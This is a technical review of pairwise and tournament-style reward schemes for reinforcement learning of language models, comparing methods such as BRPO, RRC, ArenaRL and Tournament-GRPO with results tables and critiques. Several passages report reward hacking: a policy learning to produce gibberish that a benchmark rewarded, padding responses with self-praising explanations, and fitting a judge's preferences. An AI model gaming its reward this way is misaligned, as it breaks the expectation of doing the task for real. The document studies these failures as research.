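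A 70-billion-parameter model trained with Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on ByteDance's internal tests, compared with 50.9 when trained with ordinary PPO. Pairwise-RL also did better on six of eight public benchmarks. Its largest gain was 4 points on KOR-Bench, a reasoning test, but it scored 1.5 points lower than PPO on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

Some of this gain may have come from the pairwise reward model's greater accuracy rather than from the anchor. In tests on a smaller base model, it was more accurate than the pointwise one on ByteDance's data (69.5% versus 65.8%) and on unfamiliar prompts (74.4% versus 70.9%). Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy on the pointwise model's scores relative to the same anchors, which would have helped separate the two effects.

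They regard saturation as an advantage. Once the policy easily beats the anchor on a prompt, raising its score further earns little reward. This concentrates training on prompts where the two are close and could reduce reward hacking. The argument makes sense for PPO, but GRPO would largely undo the effect by dividing by the standard deviation. Saturation also weakens the signal on prompts where the policy nearly always loses, which may be where it most needs to improve.

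Xu and colleagues also varied the quality of the anchor, using a smaller model and a different set of internal tests:

| Anchor | Overall score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 responses | 40.1 |
| One random response | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

A good anchor leaves the policy room to improve, because the policy can lose to it at first and learn to win. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline beyond 30 responses to the pointwise model, whose highest scores become less reliable as it chooses among more responses. They suggest that a random response did worse as an anchor than the worst of five because its quality varied more between prompts, so the same reward corresponded to different levels of quality on different prompts.

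From the best of 5 onward, neighboring rows differ by less than half a point, so 30 may not be the best number. The 2.5-point gap between a random response and the best of 30 is stronger evidence that the anchor's quality matters.

### The policy's most likely response

An anchor can also come from the current policy. In their paper on ranking-based reward construction (RRC), Wang and colleagues use the policy's greedy response to each prompt as a baseline. Greedy decoding means the model always picks the most likely next token. The judge compares every rollout with this baseline, and the reward is the probability that the judge gives to the token naming the rollout as the winner.

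This anchor improves along with the policy, so the rollouts are unlikely to become much better than it. The rewards can still saturate because written reasoning tends to push the verdict token's probability close to 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues measured this in a generative model that reasoned about one response at a time. The probability of its final label was below 0.1 or above 0.9 in 88.3% of cases. A pairwise judge may behave somewhat differently, but it would face the same problem.

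One remedy is to leave out the reasoning, as *GRAM* (2025) does with a generative reward model that uses the other response in a pair as the reference. Wang and colleagues found that this made little difference to the trained policy. On AlpacaEval 2.0, leaving out the reasoning raised the policy's win rate from 31.4% to 32.4% with a 3-billion-parameter judge and lowered it from 35.8% to 35.1% with an 8-billion-parameter judge.

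### A random rollout from the same group

The anchor can also be one of the rollouts being judged. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to train Alibaba's Qwen3-32B-Base for creative writing, mainly in Chinese. The algorithm is called Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO).

BRPO picks one rollout at random as the anchor. The judge compares it with each of the others, writing a critique and scoring both responses from 0 to 10. A rollout that outscores the anchor gets an advantage of +1, and any other rollout gets −1. BRPO uses these values without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation. If the judge votes more than once on a pair, the rollout has to win every vote to get +1.

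With enough random anchors, this would give the same result as a round-robin. A rollout that beats 12 of the 15 others gets +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.6. BRPO estimates that average with 15 calls for the whole group, instead of the 120 that a round-robin needs. But the estimate is noisy because every rollout is compared with the same anchor. If the anchor is the third-best rollout, the fourth-best gets the same −1 as the worst.

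Jia and colleagues say that the advantages need no normalization because they average zero. The average over all possible anchors is zero if the judge is swap consistent and never calls a tie. If two responses tie, each would get −1 against the other, which pulls the average below zero.

BRPO drops a prompt if the group's advantages average above 0.6 or below −0.6, since an unusually good or bad anchor gives nearly every rollout the same result. In a group of 16, this happens when at least 13 rollouts get the same advantage. If the judge ranked the rollouts perfectly, about 40% of random anchors would make BRPO drop the prompt. A noisier judge would make this less common, because its errors make the results more even.

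Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with GRPO using a scalar reward model. They trained both from the base model and from a version already fine-tuned for writing:

| Starting model | Training | Internal writing test | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Scalar reward, GRPO | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Base | Pairwise judge, BRPO | 3.84 | 8.29 |
| Fine-tuned | Scalar reward, GRPO | 3.69 | 8.77 |
| Fine-tuned | Pairwise judge, BRPO | 3.93 | 8.68 |

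BRPO did better on the internal test and worse on WritingBench, a public benchmark. Jia and colleagues discount the score of 8.87 because that model had learned to produce gibberish, which WritingBench apparently rewarded. They don't say this about the model that scored 8.77. The internal test also has a weakness, because its scores come from another scalar reward model.

People judged 166 pairs of responses from the two fine-tuned models. They preferred BRPO's response in 28, the scalar-trained model's in 18, and neither in 120. That difference isn't statistically significant.

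The evidence is clearer that BRPO reduced one kind of reward hacking. When trained from the base model, the scalar-reward policy wrote responses 45% longer than BRPO's. Explanations of how well the response met the user's request made up about 22% of the text in its responses, compared with 4% for BRPO.

BRPO did better on the internal test with a less accurate judge. On Alibaba's two sets of writing preferences, the pairwise judge was right on 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs, while the scalar model was right on 64.7% and 62.8%. A reward model's accuracy on existing responses doesn't show how easily a policy can learn to exploit it. The experiment changed the judge, its training data and the reinforcement-learning algorithm all at once, so it doesn't show whether the random anchor helped.

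### Several fixed anchors, or wins within the group

Wang and colleagues developed RRC to avoid using token probabilities as rewards. One version prepares several anchors for each prompt by sampling from a fixed reference policy. The judge compares every rollout with every anchor, in a random order, and the reward is

r(y) = 0.1 × (number of anchors that y beats)

With eight anchors, the reward has nine possible levels, while a single comparison gives only two. Dividing the number of wins by eight gives a response's average win rate against the anchors, which is a score for one response, although Wang and colleagues call this a ranking. The reward can still saturate. For example, if all eight anchors have a Bradley–Terry score of 0, rollouts with scores of 3 and 4 will both beat every anchor 59% of the time, and so get the same reward.

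The other version needs no anchors. The judge compares every pair of rollouts, and each rollout's reward is 0.1 times the number of other rollouts it beats.

Wang and colleagues want the difference between two rewards to reflect the difference in quality, and they argue that counting wins within the group achieves this. But if the verdicts contain no cycles, eight rollouts always have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so the best rollout gets the same lead whether it is far better than the second or only slightly better. Fixed anchors can preserve some information about the size of the gap, because several anchors may fall between two rollouts that differ greatly in quality.

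Verdicts within a group can form cycles, and RRC can repair them using the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with as many votes as possible. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 7 to 1 for A |
| B against C | 6 to 2 for B |
| C against A | 5 to 3 for C |

Each response has one win, so without the repair all three get the same reward. The ranking A, B, C agrees with 7 + 6 + 3 = 16 of the 24 votes, more than any other ranking. Checking every possible ranking is slow for large groups, so RRC instead accepts results in order from most to least one-sided, discarding any that would complete a cycle. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, so A must rank above C. The three responses now have 2, 1 and 0 wins, and GRPO gives them advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

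The repair is reasonable if the cycle came from noise, but less so if it reflects real preferences. It produces the same rewards as three unanimous verdicts would, even though the judge voted 5 to 3 for C over A. In an ablation, the repair raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with the 8-billion-parameter judge. It also raised scores on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by 1.3 and 1.5 points respectively.

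### What RRC achieved

Wang and colleagues trained their pointwise and generative reward models on the same labels from HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 human preferences. But only the generative model saw the annotators' written reasons, which the pointwise model's score head has no direct way to learn from.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, using eight rollouts and eight anchors per prompt. These are the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers:

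| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4% | 6.4% | 46.6 | – |
| Pointwise score | 33.2% | 7.4% | 49.8 | 8.2 hours |
| Token probability, greedy anchor | 35.8% | 7.8% | 48.3 | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56.6 | 13.2 hours |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes and repair | 40.0% | 10.4% | 57.8 | 15.2 hours |
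| Eight fixed anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 58.1 | 10.6 hours |
| Eight fixed anchors, 8 votes | 41.3% | 11.2% | 59.8 | 11.8 hours |

The 2.6-point gap between the pointwise score and the token probability could come from the written reasons. The reasons can't explain the further gains, because the token-probability baseline and both versions of RRC use generative reward models trained on the same data. Replacing the greedy anchor with eight fixed anchors raised the AlpacaEval result by another 3.6 points, and voting added 1.9.

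The within-group method and the fixed anchors performed about equally well on AlpacaEval. With the benchmark's 805 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so the 0.7-point difference between the two methods means little. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the within-group method scored slightly higher, at 36.4% against 35.8%.

RRC's gains didn't come only from making more judge calls. In a test with 3-billion-parameter reward models, Wang and colleagues gave the token-probability baseline as many calls as RRC. It reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, well below both versions of RRC. They conclude that rankings are better rewards than scores, but RRC also compared each rollout with several different responses, while the baseline's repeated calls only estimated more precisely whether the rollout beat one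 greedy response. Averaging win probabilities over the same eight anchors would have been a fairer test of rankings against scores.

Adding anchors improved results with diminishing returns, and performance leveled off or fell slightly at 256 anchors. Wang and colleagues suggest that so many samples from one model become repetitive. Voting also improved results, which suggests that the rollouts weren't already beating every anchor easily. If they had been, extra votes would have made their rewards even more alike.

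*RankBuffer* (2026), an outside test of both versions, trained Qwen3-8B with a general-purpose Qwen model as the judge. Of the existing ranking methods it tested, counting wins within the group performed best, ahead of fixed anchors. The same Qwen model also judged the final benchmarks, so these results may partly reflect how well each policy learned that judge's preferences.

### Whether fixed anchors save judge calls

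In Wang and colleagues' main experiments, fixed anchors required more judge calls than comparing every pair of rollouts, although the paper presents anchors as the more scalable version. Eight rollouts and eight anchors need 64 comparisons, while eight rollouts compared with each other need 28. With voting, the totals are 512 and 224.

Their own formula gives the condition for a saving. With m rollouts and n anchors, the anchors need fewer calls only if

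n < (m − 1) / 2

For eight rollouts, this means at most three anchors. Wang and colleagues call the condition typical in practice, but their main experiments don't meet it. Eight anchors need fewer calls than a round-robin only with 18 or more rollouts (at 18, 144 calls versus 153). The paper also describes the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, as growing in proportion to m · log m, but it grows with m².

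Training with fixed anchors was still faster, at 10.6 hours compared with 13.2. This may be because the judge can compare each rollout with prepared anchors as soon as the rollout is finished, without waiting for the rest of the group. Fewer judge calls can't explain the speedup, because voting multiplied the calls by eight and added only 1.2 hours. The calls apparently weren't the main bottleneck on this hardware, but a developer with less capacity for running the judge might not see the same speedup.

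### Whether the anchor should change with the policy

Jia and colleagues, who developed BRPO, and Wang and colleagues, who developed RRC, disagree about fixed anchors. Jia and colleagues considered using a good response from an earlier round, but found that the policy's responses soon surpassed it. They don't report numbers for this. Wang and colleagues argue against taking anchors from the current policy, since a response's reward can then fall just because the anchors have improved. This is less of a problem in GRPO, which cancels any change that affects the whole group equally.

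*RankBuffer* tested fixed and changing anchors. It keeps an ordered list of anchors for each prompt, which starts with four, and has the judge place each rollout in the list. If several rollouts land between the same two anchors, the judge ranks them in another call. This took about nine calls per group of eight rollouts, though each call is long because the judge reads the whole list.

As training continues, *RankBuffer* adds some of the policy's rollouts to the list and removes anchors that have stopped being useful. The table shows average scores on four writing and chat benchmarks:

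| Source of the first anchors | Anchors frozen after the first epoch | Anchors updated throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar, a dataset of ranked responses | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| The policy's own early rollouts | 56.5 | 55.3 |

Updating the anchors helped when the first ones came from the dataset and hurt when they came from the policy. Differences of one or two points could also come from chance variation between training runs, so the results don't clearly support either side of the disagreement. The policy did surpass some of its original anchors, though. Lists that started with Nectar responses grew from an average of 4 anchors to about 7.5 in four epochs, and many of the additions were better than everything already on the list.

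ArenaRL uses a reference response only as a first step, to seed a knockout tournament among the rollouts.

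## Turning comparisons into rewards with tournaments

A tournament compares the rollouts in a group with one another and rewards each one for its results. In a round-robin, the reward is the win rate:

r(yᵢ) = (number of rollouts that yᵢ beats) / (n − 1)

RRC's within-group version works this way apart from a constant factor. So does Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method for training image generators. Other schemes save judge calls by leaving some comparisons out:

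| Scheme | Who meets whom | Comparisons for 8 rollouts | Comparisons for 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Every rollout meets every other | 28 | 120 |
| Knockout | Rollouts meet in random pairs, and losers drop out | 7 | 15 |
| Seeded knockout | Comparisons with an anchor give a rough order, and the draw keeps the strongest apart | 14 | 30 |
| Double elimination | A rollout drops out after two defeats | 14 | 30 |
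| Swiss pairing | Rollouts with equal records meet, and nobody drops out | 12 | 32 |
| Live opponents | Each new rollout meets the current best, median and worst | 18 | 42 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers.

Double elimination protects a good rollout from a single wrong verdict. Swiss pairing, which comes from chess, runs for a fixed number of rounds (three for eight rollouts) and ranks the rollouts by their wins. If two tie, the one whose opponents won more ranks higher.

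Win rates aren't comparable between rollouts that have faced different opponents. Winning one comparison out of two is stronger evidence of quality against the two best rollouts than against the two worst. A developer can correct for this by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the available comparisons, which accounts for each opponent's strength.

### What a knockout leaves undecided

Call eight rollouts A to H, from best to worst, and suppose that the judge is always right. One random draw might go like this:

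| Round | Results | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A beats B, G beats H, C beats F, D beats E | B, H, F, E |
| 2 | A beats G, C beats D | G, D |
| 3 | A beats C | C |

A comes first and C second. D and G share third and fourth place, and B, E, F and H share the last four places. The knockout doesn't order the members of either group, so 48 complete rankings are consistent with it.

Some of the places the tournament does decide are wrong, even though the judge made no mistakes. B, the second-best rollout, finishes below G, the second-worst, because B lost to A, the best, in the first round. In a random draw of eight, the two best rollouts meet in the first round one time in seven, and the second-best reaches the final only four times in seven.

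None of this matters for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the winner. *Reward Reasoning Model* tested a knockout on eight solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems. With the 32-billion-parameter judge, the knockout's winner was correct 90.0% of the time. Elo ratings from a round-robin among the solutions raised this only to 90.3%. Choosing a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 91.7%. The paper takes the idea of a knockout from PairJudge RM, an earlier pairwise reward model for best-of-n sampling.

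For reinforcement learning, *Reward Reasoning Model* uses Elo ratings instead, because GRPO needs a reward for every rollout. If the reward were the number of wins in the knockout above, A would get an advantage of 2.02 and C would get 1.07. B and H would both get −0.83, so training would discourage B, the second-best rollout, as strongly as H, the worst.

### ArenaRL's seeded knockout

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a seeded knockout to train agents that plan trips and write research reports. Each rollout includes the agent's reasoning, its calls to tools such as map search, and its final answer.

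They object to pointwise rewards for the usual reason, that similar responses get similar scores. As an example, they scored the rollouts for one query many times and measured how much each rollout's score varied between repeats. This noise was comparable to the spread of scores across the group in a single round. That spread already includes noise, so if the noise and the spread were exactly equal, the scores would contain almost no information about which rollout was better. But an example from one query doesn't establish how common this is, and the argument for tournaments also requires pairwise verdicts to vary less between repeats on the same rollouts.

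Seeding starts with a greedy response from the policy. This response serves as the anchor and also competes in the tournament. The judge compares every other rollout with the anchor in both orders and gives each response a score. These scores determine the seeds, with the anchor's score averaged over its comparisons.

In a group of eight, seed 1 then meets seed 8, 2 meets 7, 3 meets 6, and 4 meets 5. If the higher seed always wins, seeds 1 and 2 meet only in the final. With accurate seeds and verdicts, no rollout finishes below one that lost in an earlier round, which fixes B's problem in the random draw.

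ArenaRL ranks rollouts that lose in the same round by the sum of the scores the judge has given each of them so far. The judge has never compared the four first-round losers with one another (unless one of them is the anchor), so half of the ranking depends on comparing scores from separate calls, which the tournament was meant to avoid. The common anchor makes those scores more comparable, but the first-round opponents differ, so seed 8 may get a lower score beside seed 1 than it would have beside seed 4.

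The final ranks, numbered from 0 for the best, become evenly spaced rewards:

r(yᵢ) = 1 − rank(yᵢ) / (n − 1)

GRPO then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation as usual. For eight rollouts, the advantages are always 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22, −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

### How much the scheme matters

Zhang and colleagues compared five schemes using groups of eight. They started from Qwen3-8B-Base, fine-tuned on 2,600 example rollouts, and tested the trained agents on 250 travel requests. Two language models compared each agent's rollout with one from a stronger proprietary model. The win rate leaves out ties and averages over five kinds of request, one of which is searching for places nearby:

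| Scheme | Average win rate | Nearby search | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Anchor only | 27.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Swiss pairing | 28.3% | 43.0% | 24.6% |
| Double elimination | 30.2% | 52.4% | 24.6% |
| Seeded knockout | 32.5% | 69.9% | 23.2% |
| Round-robin | 32.9% | 66.3% | 24.5% |

The seeded knockout nearly matches the round-robin with half as many comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it offers the best tradeoff. But the last column shows that almost all of the difference between the schemes comes from nearby search, which had only 50 test requests. On the other four kinds of request, comparing every rollout with an anchor worked as well as any tournament and took half as many comparisons as the seeded knockout.

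In the main experiment, the seeded knockout had a win rate of 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO with pointwise scores. The knockout's win rate rose from 32.5% to 41.8% because the main experiment used groups of 16 instead of eight. With groups of two, it was 20.8%. A larger group gives the policy more chances to produce a good rollout to learn from, but it also takes more computation. A seeded knockout of 16 needs 60 judge calls when each pair is judged in both orders.

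The form of the reward explains only part of the gap between 41.8% and 16.4%. The pointwise judge read just the final answer, while the tournament judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. The language models that evaluated the agents scored the reasoning too, so the test partly measured something that only the tournament had rewarded. One of the two evaluators, Qwen3-Max, was also the judge during training. The GRPO policy's win rate didn't rise above its starting point of 16.4%, which suggests that GRPO was a weak baseline.

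The difference is even harder to interpret on research reports, where the tournament-trained agent's win rate was 64.3% and the GRPO-trained agent's was 25.2%. These figures count only valid answers, which the tournament-trained agent produced for 99% of the 100 test requests and the GRPO-trained agent for 17%. When an agent failed to produce a valid answer, it was often because it ran out of room in its context window.

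Ordinary writing tasks, which involve no tool calls, give a fairer comparison, and the tournament's lead on them is smaller. Averaged over three public benchmarks, the model scored 72.2 out of 100 before reinforcement learning, 73.6 after training with pointwise GRPO, and 80.3 after training with the tournament.

### Drawing the knockout again

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of lucky draws by running several knockouts on the same group, each with a new random draw. A rollout earns one point for every win. The method then rescales the totals so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, and GRPO computes advantages from these rewards.

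In another version, the judge reads four rollouts at a time and picks two winners. A tournament of eight rollouts then takes three calls instead of seven, though each call is longer.

With enough repeats, a good rollout's early meeting with the best one no longer matters much. But the rewards don't approach those of a round-robin. If the judge is always right, GRPO's advantages are:

| Rollout | Round-robin | The single knockout above | Many knockouts |
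|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.53 | 2.02 | 2.32 |
| B | 1.09 | −0.83 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.21 |
| E | −0.22 | −0.83 | −0.46 |
| F | −0.65 | −0.83 | −0.64 |
| G | −1.09 | 0.12 | −0.80 |
| H | −1.53 | −0.83 | −0.96 |

The best rollout wins every knockout it enters, while the second-best wins fewer than half as many comparisons on average. Repeated knockouts therefore mostly reinforce the best rollout. They need fewer reward model calls than a round-robin, but this concentration on one rollout could make them better or worse for training.

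Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to research questions on the web and write long answers, with eight rollouts per prompt. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for each question. The table shows overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for such answers:

| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs | Judge calls per group | Training time |
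|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, GRPO with a score for each criterion | 42.79 | 41.20 | 40–56 | – |
| Pointwise, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 | 40–56 | – |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 | 28 | 88.6 hours |
| One knockout | 42.40 | 50.20 | 7 | 59.7 hours |
| Two knockouts | 51.01 | 52.96 | 14 | 62.9 hours |
| Three knockouts | 52.28 | 47.81 | 21 | 67.8 hours |
| Four knockouts | 46.33 | 55.04 | 28 | 73.1 hours |
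| Eight knockouts | 46.98 | 53.84 | 56 | – |

(GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalizes several rewards separately before combining them.)

After one epoch, running three knockout tournaments beat comparing all pairs by 6 points with a quarter fewer calls, and beat the best pointwise method by 9.5 points. After two epochs, the three knockouts scored lower than all pairs, and GDPO, which uses only pointwise scores, had caught up with all pairs.

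Adding knockouts didn't consistently raise the score. Going from three to four lowered it by 6 points after one epoch and raised it by 7 after two. Repeating the tournament should mainly make the average more precise, and each result comes from a single training run, so these changes are more likely due to chance differences between runs. If chance can move a score by 6 points, it can also explain the 6-point lead over comparing all pairs.

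Averaging over settings gives a more cautious estimate than picking the best one. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings, five with pairs and five with groups of four. The average score across all ten was 47.1 after one epoch and 51.8 after two, in both cases only about a point higher than comparing all pairs.

The training times don't follow the number of calls. Four knockouts and all pairs both need 28 calls, but the knockouts took 15 hours less. The five pointwise methods took 11.5 hours on average, while a single knockout took 59.7 hours with only seven calls per group. Each further knockout added 3 to 5 hours. Most of the time must have gone into something other than these calls, perhaps longer rollouts, so the saving of 21 hours with three knockouts may not carry over to another system.

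In the main tests, the same model was both the training judge and the evaluator, so a policy could score well by learning that model's preferences. Yang and colleagues checked for this by rescoring models from the first epoch with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had not been used to train them. The models trained with groups of four scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for the best pointwise method. The tournament's advantage therefore doesn't come only from fitting one judge's preferences, although both judges are from Alibaba's Qwen family.

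The gaps were much smaller on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical questions. Using one to four knockouts gave scores between 51.1 and 52.5, comparing all pairs gave 51.7, and the best pointwise method gave 50.6. Only one of the four knockout settings beat comparing all pairs.

### Choosing opponents as rollouts finish

A seeded knockout can't start until all of its seeds are available, and later rounds have to wait for the winners of earlier ones. In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) start judging while the policy is still generating rollouts. As soon as a rollout finishes, the judge compares it with the current best, median and worst of those already finished. In a group of eight, the second rollout has one possible opponent, the third has two, and the remaining five have three each, for a total of 18 comparisons.

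The results are uneven, because a rollout that stays in first or last place keeps meeting new arrivals. Zhou and colleagues therefore fit a Bradley–Terry score βᵢ to each rollout by minimizing

loss = −Σ [ o · log σ(βᵢ − βⱼ) + (1 − o) · log σ(βⱼ − βᵢ) ] + ½ · Σ βᵢ²

For each comparison, o is ½ for a tie, above ½ if rollout i won and below ½ if it lost. Every comparison enters the sum twice, once from each side. The last term pulls the scores toward zero. Without it, a rollout that won all its comparisons could get an infinite score. If the only comparison were a single win with o = 1, the two rollouts' scores would be about 1.04 apart, which implies the winner has a 74% chance of winning again.

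The judge sees each pair in only one order, chosen at random, which keeps the cost at one call per comparison.

Unlike ArenaRL, Reasoning Arena trains on problems with checkable answers. It uses the checking program's reward unless all eight rollouts are correct or all eight are wrong. The rollouts in such a group get the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. These groups go to the tournament, where the judge sees the correct answer and compares the rollouts' written reasoning.

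Zhou and colleagues trained Ministral 3 8B, an open model from Mistral, mainly with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the judge, and averaged the results over six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding:

| Reward | Groups the judge reads | Average calls per group | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program only | None | 0 | 46.3 |
| Pointwise judge only | All | 8 | 47.3 |
| Round-robin only | All | 28 | 51.6 |
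| Program, then pointwise judge | 47% | 3.8 | 51.3 |
| Program, then round-robin | 45% | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Program, then live opponents | 43% | 7.7 | 53.9 |

The paper labels the round-robin on all groups "ArenaRL", but it isn't ArenaRL's seeded knockout.

Using a pointwise judge when the program can't tell the rollouts apart raises the score by 5 points, and replacing that judge with a tournament adds another 2 to 3. The pointwise judge could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, with 1 meaning completely correct. When every answer in a group is right, many rollouts would presumably get the same grade, so a finer scale might have closed some of the gap between the judge and the tournament.

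Live opponents did as well as the round-robin with fewer calls, but each training step took longer. The average step took 13.0 units of time, compared with 10.4 for the round-robin and 17.7 for the checking program alone. The policy trained with live opponents wrote long responses, which may have outweighed the time saved by making fewer calls. Training with the checking program alone was slowest because it discards groups with identical rewards and has to replace them, so it generated 908 rollouts per step, about twice as many as either tournament version.

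### Close groups count as much as clear ones

Like RRC's win counts, ArenaRL's ranks show which responses did better, but not by how much. Zhang and colleagues criticize GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise when pointwise scores are close. ArenaRL's rewards have the same weakness, since a group of nearly tied responses gets ranks just as far apart as any other group's.

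With pointwise scores, a developer can at least keep the size of the differences by leaving out the division. That doesn't help with ranks, which have already discarded it. A round-robin based on win probabilities retains it. The table compares the two rewards for three groups of four rollouts, after subtracting the mean but without dividing by the standard deviation:

| Bradley–Terry scores | Reward from ranks | Reward from average win probability |
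|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50 | 0.35, 0.13, −0.13, −0.35 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50 | 0.05, 0.02, −0.02, −0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.17, −0.17, −0.50, in a random order | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, four equally good rollouts get the same set of rank-based rewards as four very different ones. If the judge has no bias, the order is random and the errors cancel over many prompts, though they still make each update noisier. A biased judge does more harm. If it slightly prefers longer responses, length will tend to decide the order of equally good rollouts, and training will push toward length as strongly as it would toward a real difference in quality.

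This matters most late in training, when nearly half of the Open Rubric System's comparisons gave contradictory results after the order of the responses was swapped. A ranking would still have to order those rollouts. ArenaRL's published procedure breaks even exact ties, in favor of the rollout listed second in the bracket, which in the first round is the lower seed.

Repeating the knockout can show that the rollouts in a group are close in quality, but Tournament-GRPO discards this information when it rescales their win totals to run from 0 to 1. Eight equally good rollouts would each average 0.875 wins per knockout, so their totals would become relatively similar after many repeats. If any gap remained, the rescaling would still map the highest total to 1 and the lowest to 0.

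Reasoning Arena lets the judge call a tie, and a group in which every verdict is a tie gets no advantages. But it stretches its scores in the same way. Suppose 17 of the 18 verdicts are ties and one is a win. If the other six rollouts' scores land midway between the winner's and the loser's, that one win gives the winner an advantage of 2 and the loser −2.

Zhou and colleagues cite the large average size of their method's advantages as a sign of a denser and stronger training signal, but normalization guarantees much of that size. Eight evenly spaced ranks have an average absolute advantage of 0.87 after normalization, even if the order is random. The higher benchmark scores are better evidence that the judge's preferences contain useful information.

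Their own examples show that those preferences can rest on slight grounds. In one, two rollouts solved a problem correctly by the same method, and the judge preferred the one that stated a condition more explicitly. In another, the correct answer was 27. One rollout guessed 41 with little reasoning, and the other answered 20 after claiming to see a pattern in small cases. The judge preferred the second because its answer was closer and it showed some reasoning, although the pattern was false. If those were the only two rollouts in the group, GRPO would reinforce the false pattern exactly as strongly as it would reinforce a correct proof paired with a wrong one.

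A developer could reduce the problem by rewarding average win probabilities without dividing by the standard deviation, or by skipping groups where most verdicts are ties or change when the two responses are swapped. Both remedies depend on the judge's output showing when a comparison is close. Judges that reason before their verdict often give near-certain probabilities even for close comparisons, so the developer would have to estimate closeness from repeated calls, which adds back some of the calls that the tournament saved.

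## Training against the policy's own responses

If preferences contain a cycle, the choice of anchor decides which response training favors. These are the rewards when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7:

| Anchor | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Training favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | C |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | B |

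When A is the anchor, training pushes the policy toward C, although 70% of people prefer B to C. Updating the anchor to the policy's latest response doesn't help, because training then moves the policy from C to B, then to A, and then back to C.

The choice of anchor can change which response gets the highest reward, even without a cycle. In the earlier typo example, A beats both B and its flawed copy C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. With A or B as the anchor, A gets the highest reward. With C as the anchor, B gets 0.95 and A gets 0.55.

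### A policy that no other policy beats

Instead of fixing the opponent, a developer can look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = argmax over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ]

P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a response sampled from π beats one sampled from π′. The inner minimum finds the toughest opponent for π, and the outer maximum finds the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. If both players use π*, neither can gain by switching, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium.

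In the cycle, suppose a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Its chances of winning are

against A: 0.5 + 0.2 · (c − b)

against B: 0.5 + 0.2 · (a − c)

against C: 0.5 + 0.2 · (b − a)

The three brackets add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative, and the policy loses to the corresponding response more than half the time. The only solution is therefore the equal mixture, which produces each response a third of the time and wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent.

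When one response beats all the others, the equilibrium is to write that response every time. In the typo example, that response is A, which the Bradley–Terry fit ranked below B.

### Nash-MD

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training a pairwise preference model and then searching for this equilibrium. They add a KL penalty for both players, with strength τ, which keeps each close to a reference policy μ and guarantees that there is only one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps:

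1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy: π̃(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)
2. Make responses that beat the blend more likely: π_new(y) ∝ π̃(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π̃) )

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1, and η is the step size.

A language model has far too many possible responses for training to update each one separately, so the practical version samples one response from the policy and another from a blend of the policy and the reference policy. It rewards the first by its probability of beating the second, which takes one judge call per rollout. A parameter β sets the blend, from only the policy at β = 0 to only the reference policy at β = 1.

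Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. Their pairwise model reached about 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for a pointwise model of the same size trained on the same comparisons. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, then compared the trained policies:

| Training | Win rate against the reference policy | Win rate against the Bradley–Terry baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 99.0% | – |
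| Always against the reference policy (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
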